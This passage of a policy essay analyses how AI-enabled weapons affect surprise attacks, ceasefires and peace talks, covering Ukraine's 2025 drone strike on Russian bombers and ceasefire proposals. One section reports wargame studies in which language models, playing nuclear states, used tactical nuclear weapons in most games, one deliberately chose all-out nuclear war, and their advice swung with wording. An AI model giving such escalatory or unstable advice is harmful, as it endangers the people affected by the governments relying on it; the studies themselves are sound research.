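Suppose A could settle today for half of the stake. Another year of war would lose it 0.05 of the stake, but a breakthrough might let it demand 0.8 next year. Without a breakthrough, A can still settle for half. Waiting is better for A if the chance of a breakthrough is above one in six, because 0.05 is a sixth of the 0.3 that A hopes to gain. If A would lose 0.15 from a year of war, the chance has to be above one in two. Higher losses therefore make A more willing to settle, but a government that thinks a breakthrough is likely may accept large losses and keep fighting.

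If side A is expected to make a breakthrough, side B has a strong reason to settle before it happens. But B gains little from signing an agreement if A could break it afterwards, which is the commitment problem behind preventive war. If each side expects to make the breakthrough itself, at least one of them is wrong, but neither will want to accept an equal compromise.

The link between stalemate and talks was open to doubt even before AI. *Words of War*, which uses daily data on fighting and negotiations, found that clear battlefield trends predict negotiations much better than stagnation does. Zartman could reply that a conflict's ripeness for talks depends on whether leaders feel trapped, which battlefield data cannot show.

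The war in Ukraine seems hard for Zartman's theory to explain, because the two sides fought on through 2026 although the front hardly moved. Each side's short-lived leads in drone warfare may have encouraged it to hope for a bigger lead, but the two sides' incompatible aims could explain the lack of a settlement just as well.

### Why talks may still work

When only one side has a first-strike advantage, it can use that advantage to gain concessions that end the war sooner. In a similar case in 1905, Russia ceded southern Manchuria and half of Sakhalin to Japan, which had demonstrated its military strength, and Japan dropped its demand for an indemnity. Min concludes that there is no real substitute for clear battlefield results in making peace. A successful surprise attack could produce such results, but it would also make the attacker's promises harder to believe.

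A government that attacks under cover of talks will also find it harder to arrange talks next time. In the example at the start of this section, B refuses to talk once it puts the chance of a trick above 43 percent, and one recent betrayal could easily raise its estimate past that. The attacker may then have to fight to the end a war that it would rather settle. Few first strikes win a war, but a government that expects its own to do so will care little about this risk.

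Mediators and allies can punish treachery too, by withholding weapons, money or future help with negotiations. But they also push unwilling governments into talks, and Min's evidence suggests that this pressure produces more insincere diplomacy. A mediator who wants to reduce the danger might therefore press for talks less often and punish their abuse more reliably.

### The attack on Russia's bomber bases

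On 1 June 2025, the day before Russian and Ukrainian delegations were due to meet in Istanbul, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia. The Security Service of Ukraine had spent about eighteen months preparing the operation, which it called Spiderweb. Its agents smuggled small drones into Russia and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, which lorries carried to places near the bases. The roofs opened by remote control and 117 drones flew out. One of the bases they reached, Belaya in Siberia, is more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine.

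Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft. American officials estimated that the drones had hit about 20 and destroyed about 10. Even by the American estimate, the loss was serious, because the targets included long-range bombers that Russia no longer builds. Russia used these bombers to fire cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities, and they are also part of its nuclear forces.

AI played a supporting role in the attack. People flew the drones by video link over Russian mobile phone networks. According to the Security Service, when some drones lost their signal, AI software guided them along a planned route to their targets. Ukrainian engineers had reportedly used museum aircraft to train the software to recognize the weak points of Soviet-era bombers. Without AI the attack would probably have destroyed fewer aircraft, but the surprise came from the smuggling and secrecy.

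The delegations met in Istanbul the next day anyway, for little more than an hour. They agreed to exchange all seriously wounded and sick prisoners and all captured soldiers under 25, and to return the bodies of 6,000 soldiers from each side. They made no progress on ending the war. Ukraine wanted a full and unconditional ceasefire. Russia offered truces of two or three days on parts of the front to collect the dead, and handed over a list of terms that included Ukrainian withdrawal from four regions. Russia then fired more than 400 drones and about 40 missiles at Ukraine in one night, which it described as its response to Ukrainian attacks. The prisoner exchanges began a week after the talks.

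The attack shows that a surprise strike need not wreck talks, at least on limited humanitarian matters in which both sides have an interest. It brought no visible concession on larger issues. But Russia had been demanding the four regions for at least a year, so nobody can tell whether its terms would have been softer or harder without the attack.

Ukraine's attack is a poor example of using talks as cover for a surprise strike. Ukraine had started to prepare long before anyone arranged the Istanbul meetings, and Russia had no reason to think the fighting had paused, because it had launched more than 470 drones at Ukraine the night before. The attack also does not show what a first strike can do at the start of a war.

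Ukraine's June 2025 drone attack on Russian bombers illustrates the problem of proving strength in peace talks. Ukraine could not have used the operation as a threat in Istanbul, because Russia would have searched lorries and moved its bombers. Ukraine could show what it was able to do only after the attack, and by then Russia knew how to guard against a repeat.

### Simulated crises between AI models

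Leaders choosing between a deal and an attack may ask AI for advice. According to *How AI could make wars go nuclear* (Keating, 2026), the general who commands US forces in South Korea told reporters that he regularly consults ChatGPT on command decisions. To study what AI might advise, researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary states.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play games as the leaders of two rival nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The seven scenarios included a test of an alliance, a race for minerals, a threat to a government's survival and a crisis in which each side feared a nuclear first strike.

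In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. The two sides chose at the same time from 30 options, ranging from complete surrender to nuclear attacks on cities. Occasionally, the program replaced a nuclear-level action with a more severe one to simulate an accident.

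At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, those meant for military targets, in 95 percent of the games. The percentages below are out of the 14 games each model played.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons or went further | Threatened a strategic nuclear strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
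| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out nuclear war, on the fourth turn of the game about a feared first strike. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the program's accidents escalated its already extreme choices. In the same scenario, Claude began by returning its forces to their starting positions, reasoning that the available intelligence had significant gaps and that acting on it might cause the war Claude was trying to prevent. So a warning of imminent attack did not make every model attack sooner.

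GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of the games without a deadline and in all of those with one, and its win rate rose from zero to 75 percent. In one game it was restrained for most of 18 turns, and Gemini took its final nuclear warnings for a bluff. GPT-5.2 then ordered several nuclear strikes, which an accident turned into all-out war. Payne points out that the deadlines came with particular scenarios, so their effect is hard to separate from that of the stakes. In the mineral race, for example, whichever side held more territory on the last turn got everything. The finding still matters to mediators, because a deadline for talks can give a side a last reason to attack, as in Korea in July 1953.

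The models never chose any of the eight options, out of 30, that involved giving something up, even when they were losing badly. These options ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and one was to stop military activity and propose a ceasefire. The mildest action the models took was to return to their starting positions, which made up 6.9 percent of their choices. After a model took an action at the nuclear level, even if it was just a signal, its opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

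Payne suggests that training may make models unable to capitulate, or that they treat any concession as fatal to their reputation. The rules of the game are a simpler explanation. The side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the difference in severity, so a side that proposed a ceasefire while its opponent kept attacking would have lost territory. The two sides also could not end a game by agreeing on terms, and in some scenarios the models were told that a state that backed down would lose its allies. It is still odd that no model tried even a symbolic gesture in 329 turns, but the result is weak evidence of how the models would respond to a fair offer.

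The games are also weak evidence about first-mover advantage. The state that Payne labelled the aggressor won 10 of the 18 games between different models. If each side had an even chance of winning, the aggressor would win at least 10 about 41 percent of the time. Because both sides moved at once, the aggressor also did not necessarily strike first.

### How far the results depend on the test

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a very different result in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, which put AI players in a border crisis between two nuclear powers. The players set their own aims and described their moves freely instead of picking from a list. They found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When the analysts told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear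 weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves caused the difference. Still, their result suggests that a government that asks an AI how to win will get more warlike advice than one that asks how to end a dispute.

Small changes to the instructions can also reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) substantially reduced escalation in an existing wargame with two simple, non-technical changes. The language used can also affect a model's decision. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models whether to launch a nuclear attack on an opponent that could not retaliate and was already losing. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of runs in English and in none in Japanese. Five of the nine models launched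 in most runs whatever the language.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), from CSIS and the company Scale AI, is the largest recent test. It gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts. Varying the countries and wording produced 9,514 prompts, and each model answered every prompt five times, for about 380,000 answers in total. In the crisis scenarios, nuclear use made up less than 2 percent of each model's answers, while nuclear threats made up between 8 and 22 percent.

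These rates look far lower than Payne's, but part of the gap comes from counting answers instead of games. A model with a 2 percent chance of choosing nuclear use on each turn would do so at least once in about 28 percent of 16-turn games, and Payne's games averaged roughly that length. That is still well below the 64 to 86 percent Payne found. The rest of the gap probably reflects differences in the opponents, the scoring and the pressure of a long crisis.

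Jensen and colleagues also found that the advice is unstable. All five answers to the same crisis prompt agreed only 43 percent of the time, and for 24 percent of prompts a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 percent of answers) than when advising the United States (10 percent). Some of this difference may reflect real differences in strategy, but two governments in the same crisis could consult the same model and get different advice.

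The study is more encouraging about concessions than Payne's. In scenarios about whether a state should cooperate with an arms control agreement, GLM and Gemini refused about 70 percent of the time, while ERNIE and GPT-5.2 cooperated in more than half of their answers. The researchers repeated a small sample of the questions and let the models reject both options. The models did so in 14 of 24 answers on arms control, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions. Negotiators routinely make such offers, so a test that allows only yes or no may overstate how often models would refuse to cooperate.

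### Human players

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) reports similar games played by people at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The players were 214 national security experts in 48 teams, which advised an American president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. The teams first set rules for a new AI weapon, then had to respond when it misfired and caused Chinese casualties. The researchers ran the same game with GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulating the teams.

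The models chose about half of the 21 possible actions as often as the experts did. They differed on the rest, but were not always more aggressive. All three were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless the other side fired first, while GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more willing to let the AI weapon pick targets. The simulated advisers also hardly argued with each other, and describing them in the instructions as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference. An adviser on peace talks has to work out what a particular opponent would accept, so this insensitivity to character is a defect.

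Keating, a journalist at Vox, played a Chinese military leader in a later Hoover game. Every group insisted that a person approve each shot by the AI system, however dangerous the crisis became. In the script, the system malfunctioned and killed American soldiers anyway. The players' caution is some evidence that people are slow to hand such decisions to machines, but the players were policy experts who knew that nobody would die.

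None of these experiments can show what a frightened government would do, or whether it would follow an AI's advice. There is no nuclear war between great powers to compare them with, and Jensen and colleagues had no answers from human experts to compare with the models' answers. Newer models have since replaced the ones tested in all of these studies and may behave differently. The finding most likely to last is that the goal, the scoring, the deadline and the wording of a question can change an AI's advice from restraint to attack.

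### Automated nuclear threats

Nuclear threats against a country that can retaliate often fail because carrying them out would be suicidal, so the country may reasonably doubt that any leader would give the order. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested whether automation removes this doubt. They asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain and other NATO countries with a nuclear attack if they helped Estonia. Respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when a machine would carry it out.

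The idea has a precedent in a Soviet system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. If it detected a nuclear attack on Soviet territory and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to a junior officer. This made retaliation more certain and a surprise attack less attractive. Such a system might make talks safer, because neither side could hope to win by killing the other's leaders while the delegates met. Schwartz and Horowitz worry more about offensive use, as in their scenario where a state seizes land and then relies on an automatic threat to keep others out.

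Such a threat would be harder to make in practice than in a survey. The researchers told respondents that the system was automatic, but a real government would have to convince an enemy that nobody could switch it off. That might require showing how the system works, which could help the enemy disable it. The enemy might also automate its own threats, and if both sides had truly given up control, a false alarm or a small clash could start a war that neither could stop.

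Governments have so far shown little wish to automate the decision to launch nuclear weapons. Jensen and colleagues note that seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, have said in some form that people will stay in control of decisions to use them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to hand over the launch decision, and that arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines are the greater danger. But a state that thinks an automatic threat would work has a reason to break a promise of human control, or to let others suspect that it has.

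Automation would also do little to make the promises on which a peace depends more credible. A machine that launches missiles if an enemy crosses a line can make a threat more credible, but it does not stop the government that built it from attacking first.

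## Ceasefires and armistices between AI-equipped forces

A ceasefire can make a surprise attack more attractive than it was during the fighting, because soldiers who have stopped shooting are easier to catch off guard. Yet most wars between states end by agreement, which is a puzzle for the theory that first-strike advantages cause wars. If two governments fought because neither could trust the other not to attack, and their weapons still favour striking first, it is hard to see how they could stop. *The Armed Peace* (Leventoğlu and Slantchev, 2007) presents a model of how fighting itself can make a truce possible.

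### Why a truce can tempt a side to attack

In the model, two sides dispute a prize, and each has a stock of resources to fight with. Each round begins with a chance to agree on how to divide everything, including the prize. Each side then decides whether to attack, without knowing what the other will do. If neither attacks, the war is over. If either does, they fight a battle in which both lose resources and one may collapse. Either side may collapse if both attack, but if only one attacks, only the other can collapse. The survivor takes everything that is left.

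Leventoğlu and Slantchev think it is more realistic to treat surprise as an advantage in one battle than as an advantage for the whole war. Japan surprised the United States at Pearl Harbor, and Egypt and Syria surprised Israel in 1973, but neither attack decided the war. Still, surprise often decides a single battle, and one battle can end a war, as when Sparta destroyed the Athenian fleet at Aegospotami.

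Applying the model's rules to simple numbers shows when a truce holds. As in the paper's own example, each battle has an 18 percent chance of making one side collapse and destroys 1 unit of each side's holdings. The two sides have already divided the prize and have 6 units each. If A attacks by surprise, the battle leaves them with 5 units each. B has an 18 percent chance of collapsing, in which case A takes all 10. Otherwise they make peace and A keeps 5. On average the attack is worth 0.18 × 10 + 0.82 × 5 = 5.90, slightly less than the 6 units A already has, so the truce holds.

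With 7 units each, the same attack is worth 0.18 × 12 + 0.82 × 6 = 7.08. A therefore attacks, and B has the same reason to.

The truce holds with 8 units each. An unsuccessful attack would leave each side with 7 units, and at 7 they cannot stop fighting. A would then have to fight a second battle, this time against an enemy that was fighting back, which lowers the value of the attack to 7.44.

| Units each side has | Value of a surprise attack | Further battles if the attack fails | Does the truce hold? |
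|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5.90 | 0 | Yes |
| 7 | 7.08 | 0 | No |
| 8 | 7.44 | 1 | Yes |
| 9 | 9.44 | 0 | No |
| 10 | 9.80 | 1 | Yes |
| 11 | 11.80 | 0 | No |
| 12 | 12.16 | 1 | No |
| 13 | 12.67 | 2 | Yes |

The truce at 7 units fails because both sides would want to settle after one more battle. Each knows this, so a surprise attack risks very little. If B could commit to fighting until both were exhausted, the attack would be worth only 3.91 to A, and the truce would hold easily. But B cannot make that threat convincing, because B would also rather stop after the first battle.

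Fighting eventually makes a truce possible by destroying what the sides could win. In the paper's own, larger example, each side starts with 30 units and the prize is worth 12. They fight 12 battles before a truce can hold. By then the total has fallen from 72 units to 48, and an equal split gives each side 24. Either would have done better to give up the prize at the start and keep its 30. If they miss this chance to stop, they have to fight seven more battles before the next chance. If both could convincingly threaten to fight to the end, they could stop after only five battles.

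These windows for peace are rare while both sides are rich and become more frequent as they approach exhaustion. This resembles Zartman's idea that a conflict must be ripe for talks, but in the model either side can always risk another battle, so neither is ever stuck. In a working version of the paper, Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2006) suggest that if voters want short wars, democracies may have particular trouble threatening a long fight, which could prolong their wars.

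In the model, a first-strike advantage does not necessarily rule out peace, but the example's numbers are not a forecast. In the larger example, the chance that neither side collapses in the first 12 battles is about 9 percent, so nearly all such wars would end in total victory, unlike real wars. The model also assumes that peace is permanent once both sides hold their fire for a single round, whereas governments in a real ceasefire can reconsider at any time.

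### What AI would change in the model

If AI makes surprise attacks more decisive, fewer truces hold. When each side has 6 units, an attack becomes worthwhile once the victim's chance of collapse exceeds 20 percent, only slightly more than the 18 percent in the example. Battles that use up fewer units can have the same effect, because an attacker has less to fear from further fighting. If each battle uses up half a unit per side instead of a whole one, 6 units last for as many battles as 12 did before, and the truce fails, as the table shows for 12 units.

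Rearming can restore the reason to attack that destruction had removed. In the model, resources only shrink, but a real truce gives both sides time to rebuild. Two sides that stopped at 6 units each and recovered to 7 would again have a reason to attack. At its 2025 production capacity, Ukraine could add about 400,000 drones to its stocks during a one-month truce.

In the model, each side knows exactly how dangerous the other is. Software makes this much harder to know. Suppose both sides have 6 units, and an update to A's drones secretly raises the chance that a surprise attack makes B collapse from 18 to 25 percent. The attack is now worth 6.25 to A. Counting A's drones would not reveal the change, so B would still believe that the truce is safe. If B suspects an update that A has not made, it may attack first out of fear.

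AI could also make a truce safer by giving the victim some warning. Suppose B detects a coming attack half the time and fights back, so that either side may collapse. The truce then holds at every level in the table up to 12 units. Warning helps in most cases, but making a war easier to stop also weakens the deterrent to restarting it. The truce fails at 13 units, where it held before, because the two sides could now make peace again right after a failed attack, and A would have no further battles to fear.

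### What makes ceasefires last

The best-known evidence on why ceasefires last comes from Virginia Page Fortna, a political scientist at Columbia University. *Interstate Peacekeeping* (Fortna 2004) followed 48 ceasefires in wars between states after the Second World War, each until war resumed or until 1998. Fortna used a duration model, which estimates how different conditions raise or lower the risk of renewed war over time. The model can include ceasefires that were still holding when the study ended, such as the Korean armistice, without assuming that they will hold for ever.

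Fortna found that peacekeeping made peace significantly more likely to last, after accounting for other differences between the cases. In the raw figures, war resumed more often after ceasefires with peacekeepers (18 of 34, or 53 percent) than after those without them (3 of 14, or 21 percent), but this comparison is misleading if peacekeepers tend to go where another war is more likely anyway. Wars that had ended in a draw were the most likely to resume, and those in which one side had eliminated the other or replaced its government were the least likely.

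Estimates of peacekeeping's effect vary. In a Good Authority article about the January 2025 ceasefire between Israel and Hamas, Fortna wrote that peacekeeping can reduce the risk of another war by 80 percent. Caplan (2017), in *Why Peace endures*, cites a reduction of about 50 percent from her work on United Nations missions in the first decade after the Cold War. If a ceasefire without peacekeepers had a 10 percent chance of collapsing each year, it would have a 41 percent chance of collapsing within five years. Halving the yearly risk would lower that to 23 percent, and cutting the yearly risk by 80 percent would lower it to 10 percent.

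The written terms of a ceasefire also seem to matter. In *Scraps of Paper?* (2003), Fortna tested the objection that strong agreements merely reflect good prospects for peace. After controlling for how decisive the victory was, how deadly the war had been and how strong the two sides were, she still found that stronger agreements went with longer peace. The terms that made a difference included demilitarized zones, explicit guarantees by outside powers, peacekeeping and joint commissions to settle disputes.

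Chiba (2015) considers the evidence mixed on whether strong agreements make peace last longer. Governments that already expect peace to last may find it easier to agree on strict terms, so Chiba estimated the strength of agreements and the length of peace together. He also let the effect of the terms change over time, because he expects them to matter little just after a war, when the former enemies still broadly agree. If he is right, AI could make good terms matter sooner, since a fast-changing balance of power would lead the former enemies to disagree earlier.

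Peacekeepers, demilitarized zones and arms limits also tend to appear together, which makes it hard to say how much each contributes. When Fortna controlled for the other measures, the estimated effect of peacekeeping stayed the same size but became less certain, which is not surprising with only 48 ceasefires. In more recent data on civil wars from 1989 to 2020, battles decline more sharply after a ceasefire than other kinds of violence, such as attacks on civilians, so judging a ceasefire by battles alone can make it look more successful than it is.

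Fortna finds that peace is most fragile just after the fighting stops and becomes sturdier with time, which seems to contradict the fear that rearming makes a truce more dangerous. This pattern may appear because the weakest ceasefires fail early and leave the stronger ones. Governments may also change their aims and get used to peace, which no model with fixed stakes can represent. Either way, rearming has not usually been enough to end a ceasefire that survived its first months.

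### Whether monitoring and buffer zones still work

Fortna argues that peacekeepers help by making a surprise attack harder, reducing each side's uncertainty about the other's intentions, and stopping accidents from escalating. AI most clearly weakens the first of these effects. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour would cross Korea's four-kilometre buffer zone in less than two and a half minutes. Even a zone 50 kilometres wide would give only half an hour's warning, and neither zone would stop drones smuggled in by lorry, as Ukraine's were in 2025.

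A buffer zone still makes it harder to seize land. Drones can destroy vehicles and depots, but a government that wants territory has to send soldiers to occupy it, and soldiers crossing an empty strip are easy to see and hit. With as many drones overhead as in Ukraine, crossing would be very deadly. To separate the two sides, the zone has to be empty of troops. Fortna points out that the "buffer zones" in the January 2025 deal for Gaza did not do this, because Israeli forces would occupy them.

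Preventing accidents may be the most durable benefit of monitoring. United Nations observers went to the border between Iran and Iraq after the ceasefire of 1988 and are credited with keeping several serious clashes from escalating in the first months. But monitors cannot save a truce that one side wants to break. The 1973 ceasefire in Vietnam soon broke down despite the monitors sent there.

The assumption that a halt in fighting is safe and that each side can see the other cheat is therefore only partly true. Troop movements are easier to see than ever, and separating armies still protects land. But monitors and buffer zones cannot rule out a sudden air or cyber attack, so a side that stops fighting is safe only if enough of its forces would survive one. Fortna's evidence also predates autonomous drones and most cyber weapons, so while it is a good guide to the politics of ceasefires, it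 is a much weaker guide to how quickly a modern army could exploit a lapse.

### Weapons that cannot be recalled

A drone that can finish its mission without a radio link is hard to jam, and for the same reason hard to call back. This matters least for weapons already in the air. Small attack drones usually fly for less than an hour and long-range ones for less than a day, so if a truce starts some hours after it is signed, most of them will already have come down. The twelve-hour delay in the Korean armistice would be enough for nearly all of them.

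Weapons that lie in wait for a target are a bigger problem. A drone can land beside a road and stay there until a vehicle passes, and an underwater one could lie near a harbour for weeks. The closest precedent is the law on mines, which keep killing after wars end. A 1907 treaty requires drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour after the side that laid them loses control. A 1996 protocol requires that no more than one in 1,000 anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery still work after 120 days.

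Timers could also work for drones, since they are simpler than a recall signal and need no communication. But if a side had 20,000 waiting drones that only just met the standard for scattered mines, about 20 could still attack four months into the truce.

### Telling a malfunction from a violation

Fortna notes that a ceasefire can break down because a rocket goes off by mistake or a soldier kills someone at a checkpoint. When an autonomous weapon attacks during a ceasefire, the side it hits has to decide whether the enemy ordered the attack or lost control of the weapon, and whether the enemy is lying about which happened.

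How much one side can learn from a single attack during a truce depends on how reliable the other side's weapons are. Suppose A and B have agreed to a truce, and A has 2,000 autonomous weapons, each with a one in 1,000 chance of attacking by mistake in a given month. A's weapons would then make about two accidental attacks a month. If B thought there was a 5 percent chance that A was deliberately breaking the truce, seeing an attack that month should raise B's estimate to only about 6 percent, because at least one accidental attack is likely even if A is honest. A could therefore hide small deliberate attacks among the accidents.

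If each weapon instead had only a one in 100,000 chance of a mistaken attack, a single strike should raise B's estimate from 5 to about 73 percent. Reliable weapons make cheating much easier to detect, but they also make the victim of a real accident less likely to believe the explanation.

A weapon can store its orders, its position and the images it used to choose a target. After an incident, its owner could give these records to a joint commission to help it investigate. The owner might forge them, but forgery becomes harder if the weapon sends a sealed copy to a neutral party as it operates. Weapons that keep radio silence could not do this. Governments would also have to accept that an inquiry might reveal how their targeting software works.

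### Cyber operations and hidden software

A truce on the ground does not automatically cover computer networks. Spying on a power company and preparing to shut it down may involve the same access, so a ban on preparing attacks would be very hard to enforce. A ban on all spying would be worse in one respect, because governments spy to check whether the other side is keeping its word.

Banning effects would be more practical, for example by protecting power stations, hospitals and water supplies from attack by any means. In September 2026, President Zelensky called for a mutual halt to strikes on infrastructure, which he described as a strong American proposal (Lucas 2026, *Ukraine War, Day 1,665*). Both sides can see whether a missile has hit a power station. But if malicious software causes the station to fail, investigators may need weeks to identify who was responsible, and a government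 can blame criminals or volunteers. A cyber truce therefore needs to allow more time for inquiry than an ordinary one, and a suspected breach should not trigger automatic retaliation.

Changes to software are also hard to monitor. Inspectors at ports, like those used under the Korean armistice, can check which weapons arrive, but an army can send new targeting software to all its drones in an afternoon without moving any of them. Inspectors could compare a digital fingerprint of the software with an earlier one to see whether it had changed, without learning how it works. But a government determined to cheat could make a machine report the fingerprint of software it wasn't running.

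A complete freeze on updates would be dangerous as well as hard to verify. Both sides would need to repair faults that cause accidental attacks, and the cryptographic weaknesses announced in December 2026 show that they may also have to replace the software that protects their communications. Limits on things that inspectors can count, such as launchers, long-range drones and engines, would make more sense. The software could still improve, but the limits would restrict how much damage an improvement could do.

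### What AI adds to monitoring

AI can help monitors most by searching far more images and sensor data than people could. In the Lieber Institute's *Technology, Humanity, and the End of War* (2021), Laurie Blank and three co-authors suggest keeping a drone over a contested area to record border incidents and using fixed sensors to check where military units are. Machine learning would combine the data so that both sides could negotiate from the same facts. They also propose blockchain records, which nobody can secretly alter later, though these would not show that a report was true when someone entered it.

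Suppose software checks 100,000 images a day, 10 of which show a real breach. If it finds nine of these and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 of the others, monitors will have about 109 images to check. A small team could do that in a day, but nobody could look through all 100,000. About 92 percent of the alarms would be false, though, so it would be reckless to respond to one before a person had checked it.

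The essay describes what these tools could do but gives no example of a mission that used them. The nearest large precedent, which relied more on people, is the ceasefire monitoring in eastern Ukraine by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe from 2014 to 2022. The organization used hundreds of unarmed observers, supported by drones, cameras and satellite images. It recorded hundreds of thousands of violations, although jamming often disrupted its drones. The shooting continued even though both sides could read its reports.

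Commercial satellites photographed Russian troops gathering near Ukraine's border for months before the full-scale invasion in February 2022. Better image analysis would have added little, because the disagreement was about what Russia intended. AI monitoring is therefore likely to be most useful when both sides want a truce to last and need help with accidents and rumours. Against a government that has decided to attack, it can give the victim time to prepare, which helps only if the victim acts on the warning.

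### The ceasefire proposals for Ukraine

Ukraine and its partners have planned in some detail for a ceasefire that Russia has not accepted. On 15 December 2025, European leaders proposed a European-led multinational force with American support, according to Reporter.gr's *Ουκρανία*. Ukraine would keep an army of about 800,000. The United States would lead a separate mechanism to monitor the ceasefire, identify violations and give early warning of a new attack.

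France and Britain led the planning of the force, which could include up to 15,000 troops. Air and sea monitoring would be based in neighbouring countries, and Turkey might be responsible for the Black Sea, according to SGGP's *Kịch bản hậu xung đột Ukraine của châu Âu*. Basing the monitors outside Ukraine would protect them from a sudden attack. A force of 15,000 could not hold a front of more than 1,000 kilometres, so Ukraine's army would have to do most of the fighting if Russia attacked. The foreign troops would matter mainly because an attack on them could bring their governments into the war.

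A further plan sets out what would happen if Russia broke the truce. Officials discussed it intensively in December 2025 and January 2026, according to Libertatea's *Ucraina, de acord cu SUA și Europa* (2026). Gamereactor's *Ukraine backs Western coordinated military plan to enforce future ceasefire* summarizes it from a report in the Financial Times:

1. Within 24 hours of a violation, Russia would receive a diplomatic warning. If necessary, Ukrainian forces would take limited action to stop the breach.
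2. If the fighting continued, forces from a "coalition of the willing" would intervene. Its members include several European Union countries, Britain, Norway, Iceland and Turkey.
3. If Russia expanded its attack, a Western-backed force including the American military would respond 72 hours after the first breach.

The plan addresses the main weakness that Leventoğlu and Slantchev identify. Ukraine might want to settle soon after a surprise attack, so Russia may not believe its threat to fight a long war. Outside powers that had agreed on a timetable in advance would make the attack worse for Russia, whatever Ukraine preferred. But those powers would also want peace, and Russia might doubt that they would fight.

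The timetable suits a ground offensive better than an opening strike with drones. Seventy-two hours is quick for an alliance, but a large raid on airfields could be over in one night. The threat of a response could still deter such a raid, though the response would come too late to stop it. Beginning with a warning is sensible, because it gives Russia a chance to explain a malfunction. The plan suits a cyber attack poorly, because 24 hours may be too short to identify the attacker.

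Russia has rejected the central part of these proposals. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova called any deployment of foreign troops in Ukraine completely unacceptable, and Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov ruled out every option for European peacekeepers. In late November 2026, Zelensky said Ukraine was ready to stop fighting along the existing front without recognizing Russia's annexations. *Ukraine Is Ready for a Front-Line Ceasefire. What Stands in the Way?* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026) names Russia's territorial demands and its opposition to European forces as the main obstacles.

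Negotiators from Russia, Ukraine and the United States met in Abu Dhabi on 10 and 11 November 2026. They made no breakthrough but agreed to continue the talks and invite European governments. *Officials from Europe, Ukraine, US meet to align positions* (Fenbert, 2026) reports that by 4 December the negotiators had set no date for the next round and Russia was attacking Kyiv daily. Britain and France accused Russia that day of "blatant stalling tactics".

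European governments were still adding to the plans. *Europe outlines framework for Russia peace talks, develops sanctions 'snapback' mechanism* (Nowakowsky, 2026) cites a Politico report that they wanted separate working groups on territory, ceasefire monitoring, security guarantees for Ukraine and the future of European security. They were also developing a way to restore sanctions on Russia quickly. Sanctions may be a more believable punishment for small violations than military action, because governments risk much less by imposing them.

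### Terms that could meet these problems

*Mediation Resources Peace Agreements* (2024) describes four ways to make peace credible in civil wars: outside guarantees or peacekeepers, power-sharing, measures that make cheating on a ceasefire easier to detect or more damaging to the cheater, and broad political reforms. Two states that remain enemies are unlikely to share power or reform each other's institutions, so their ceasefire would depend mostly on guarantees and measures against cheating. The terms below combine those Fortna found useful with others for AI-enabled weapons.

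| Term | Problem it addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A delay of 12 to 24 hours before the truce starts, and timers that disable waiting weapons | Autonomous weapons that nobody can recall | Some timers will fail |
| An empty zone along the front, with long-range launchers kept at declared sites | Surprise attacks and accidental clashes | Small drones are easy to hide and fly far |
| Limits on launchers, long-range drones and engines | Rearming and software that nobody can count | Better software makes each weapon more dangerous |
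| A joint commission that receives weapon records after an incident | Confusion between malfunctions and violations | The owner may forge or withhold records |
| A ban on disabling named civilian services by any means | Cyber attacks during the truce | Finding the culprit may take weeks |
| Neutral drones, sensors and satellite images, with a ban on jamming them | Hidden troop movements and disputed incidents | They cannot reveal intentions |
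| Outside responses agreed in advance, from sanctions to force | The victim's weak threat to fight a long war | The outside powers may not carry them out |

These terms need not all start at once. Fortna explains that negotiators often divide a ceasefire into phases because neither side trusts the other. Each side gives up a little and continues only if the other does the same, so it loses less if the other cheats. Two enemies might first stop attacking power stations, then withdraw from the front, and later move their long-range weapons. The early steps should leave each side able to defend itself if the other breaks the agreement.

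None of the terms protects well against a secret software upgrade. The best protection is still to have forces that can survive a surprise attack, which each side can arrange without inspecting the other. A ceasefire that freezes all military construction could weaken this protection, so negotiators would be wise to exempt shelters, decoys and air defences.

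## Judging who is winning and who has won

A government deciding whether to settle has to judge how the war is going. Outcome assessment is the judgement of who is winning or has won and what was achieved. It involves three separate questions: what an attack destroyed or disabled (battle damage assessment), which side would win if the fighting continued (a forecast), and whether a government got what it went to war for (a political verdict).

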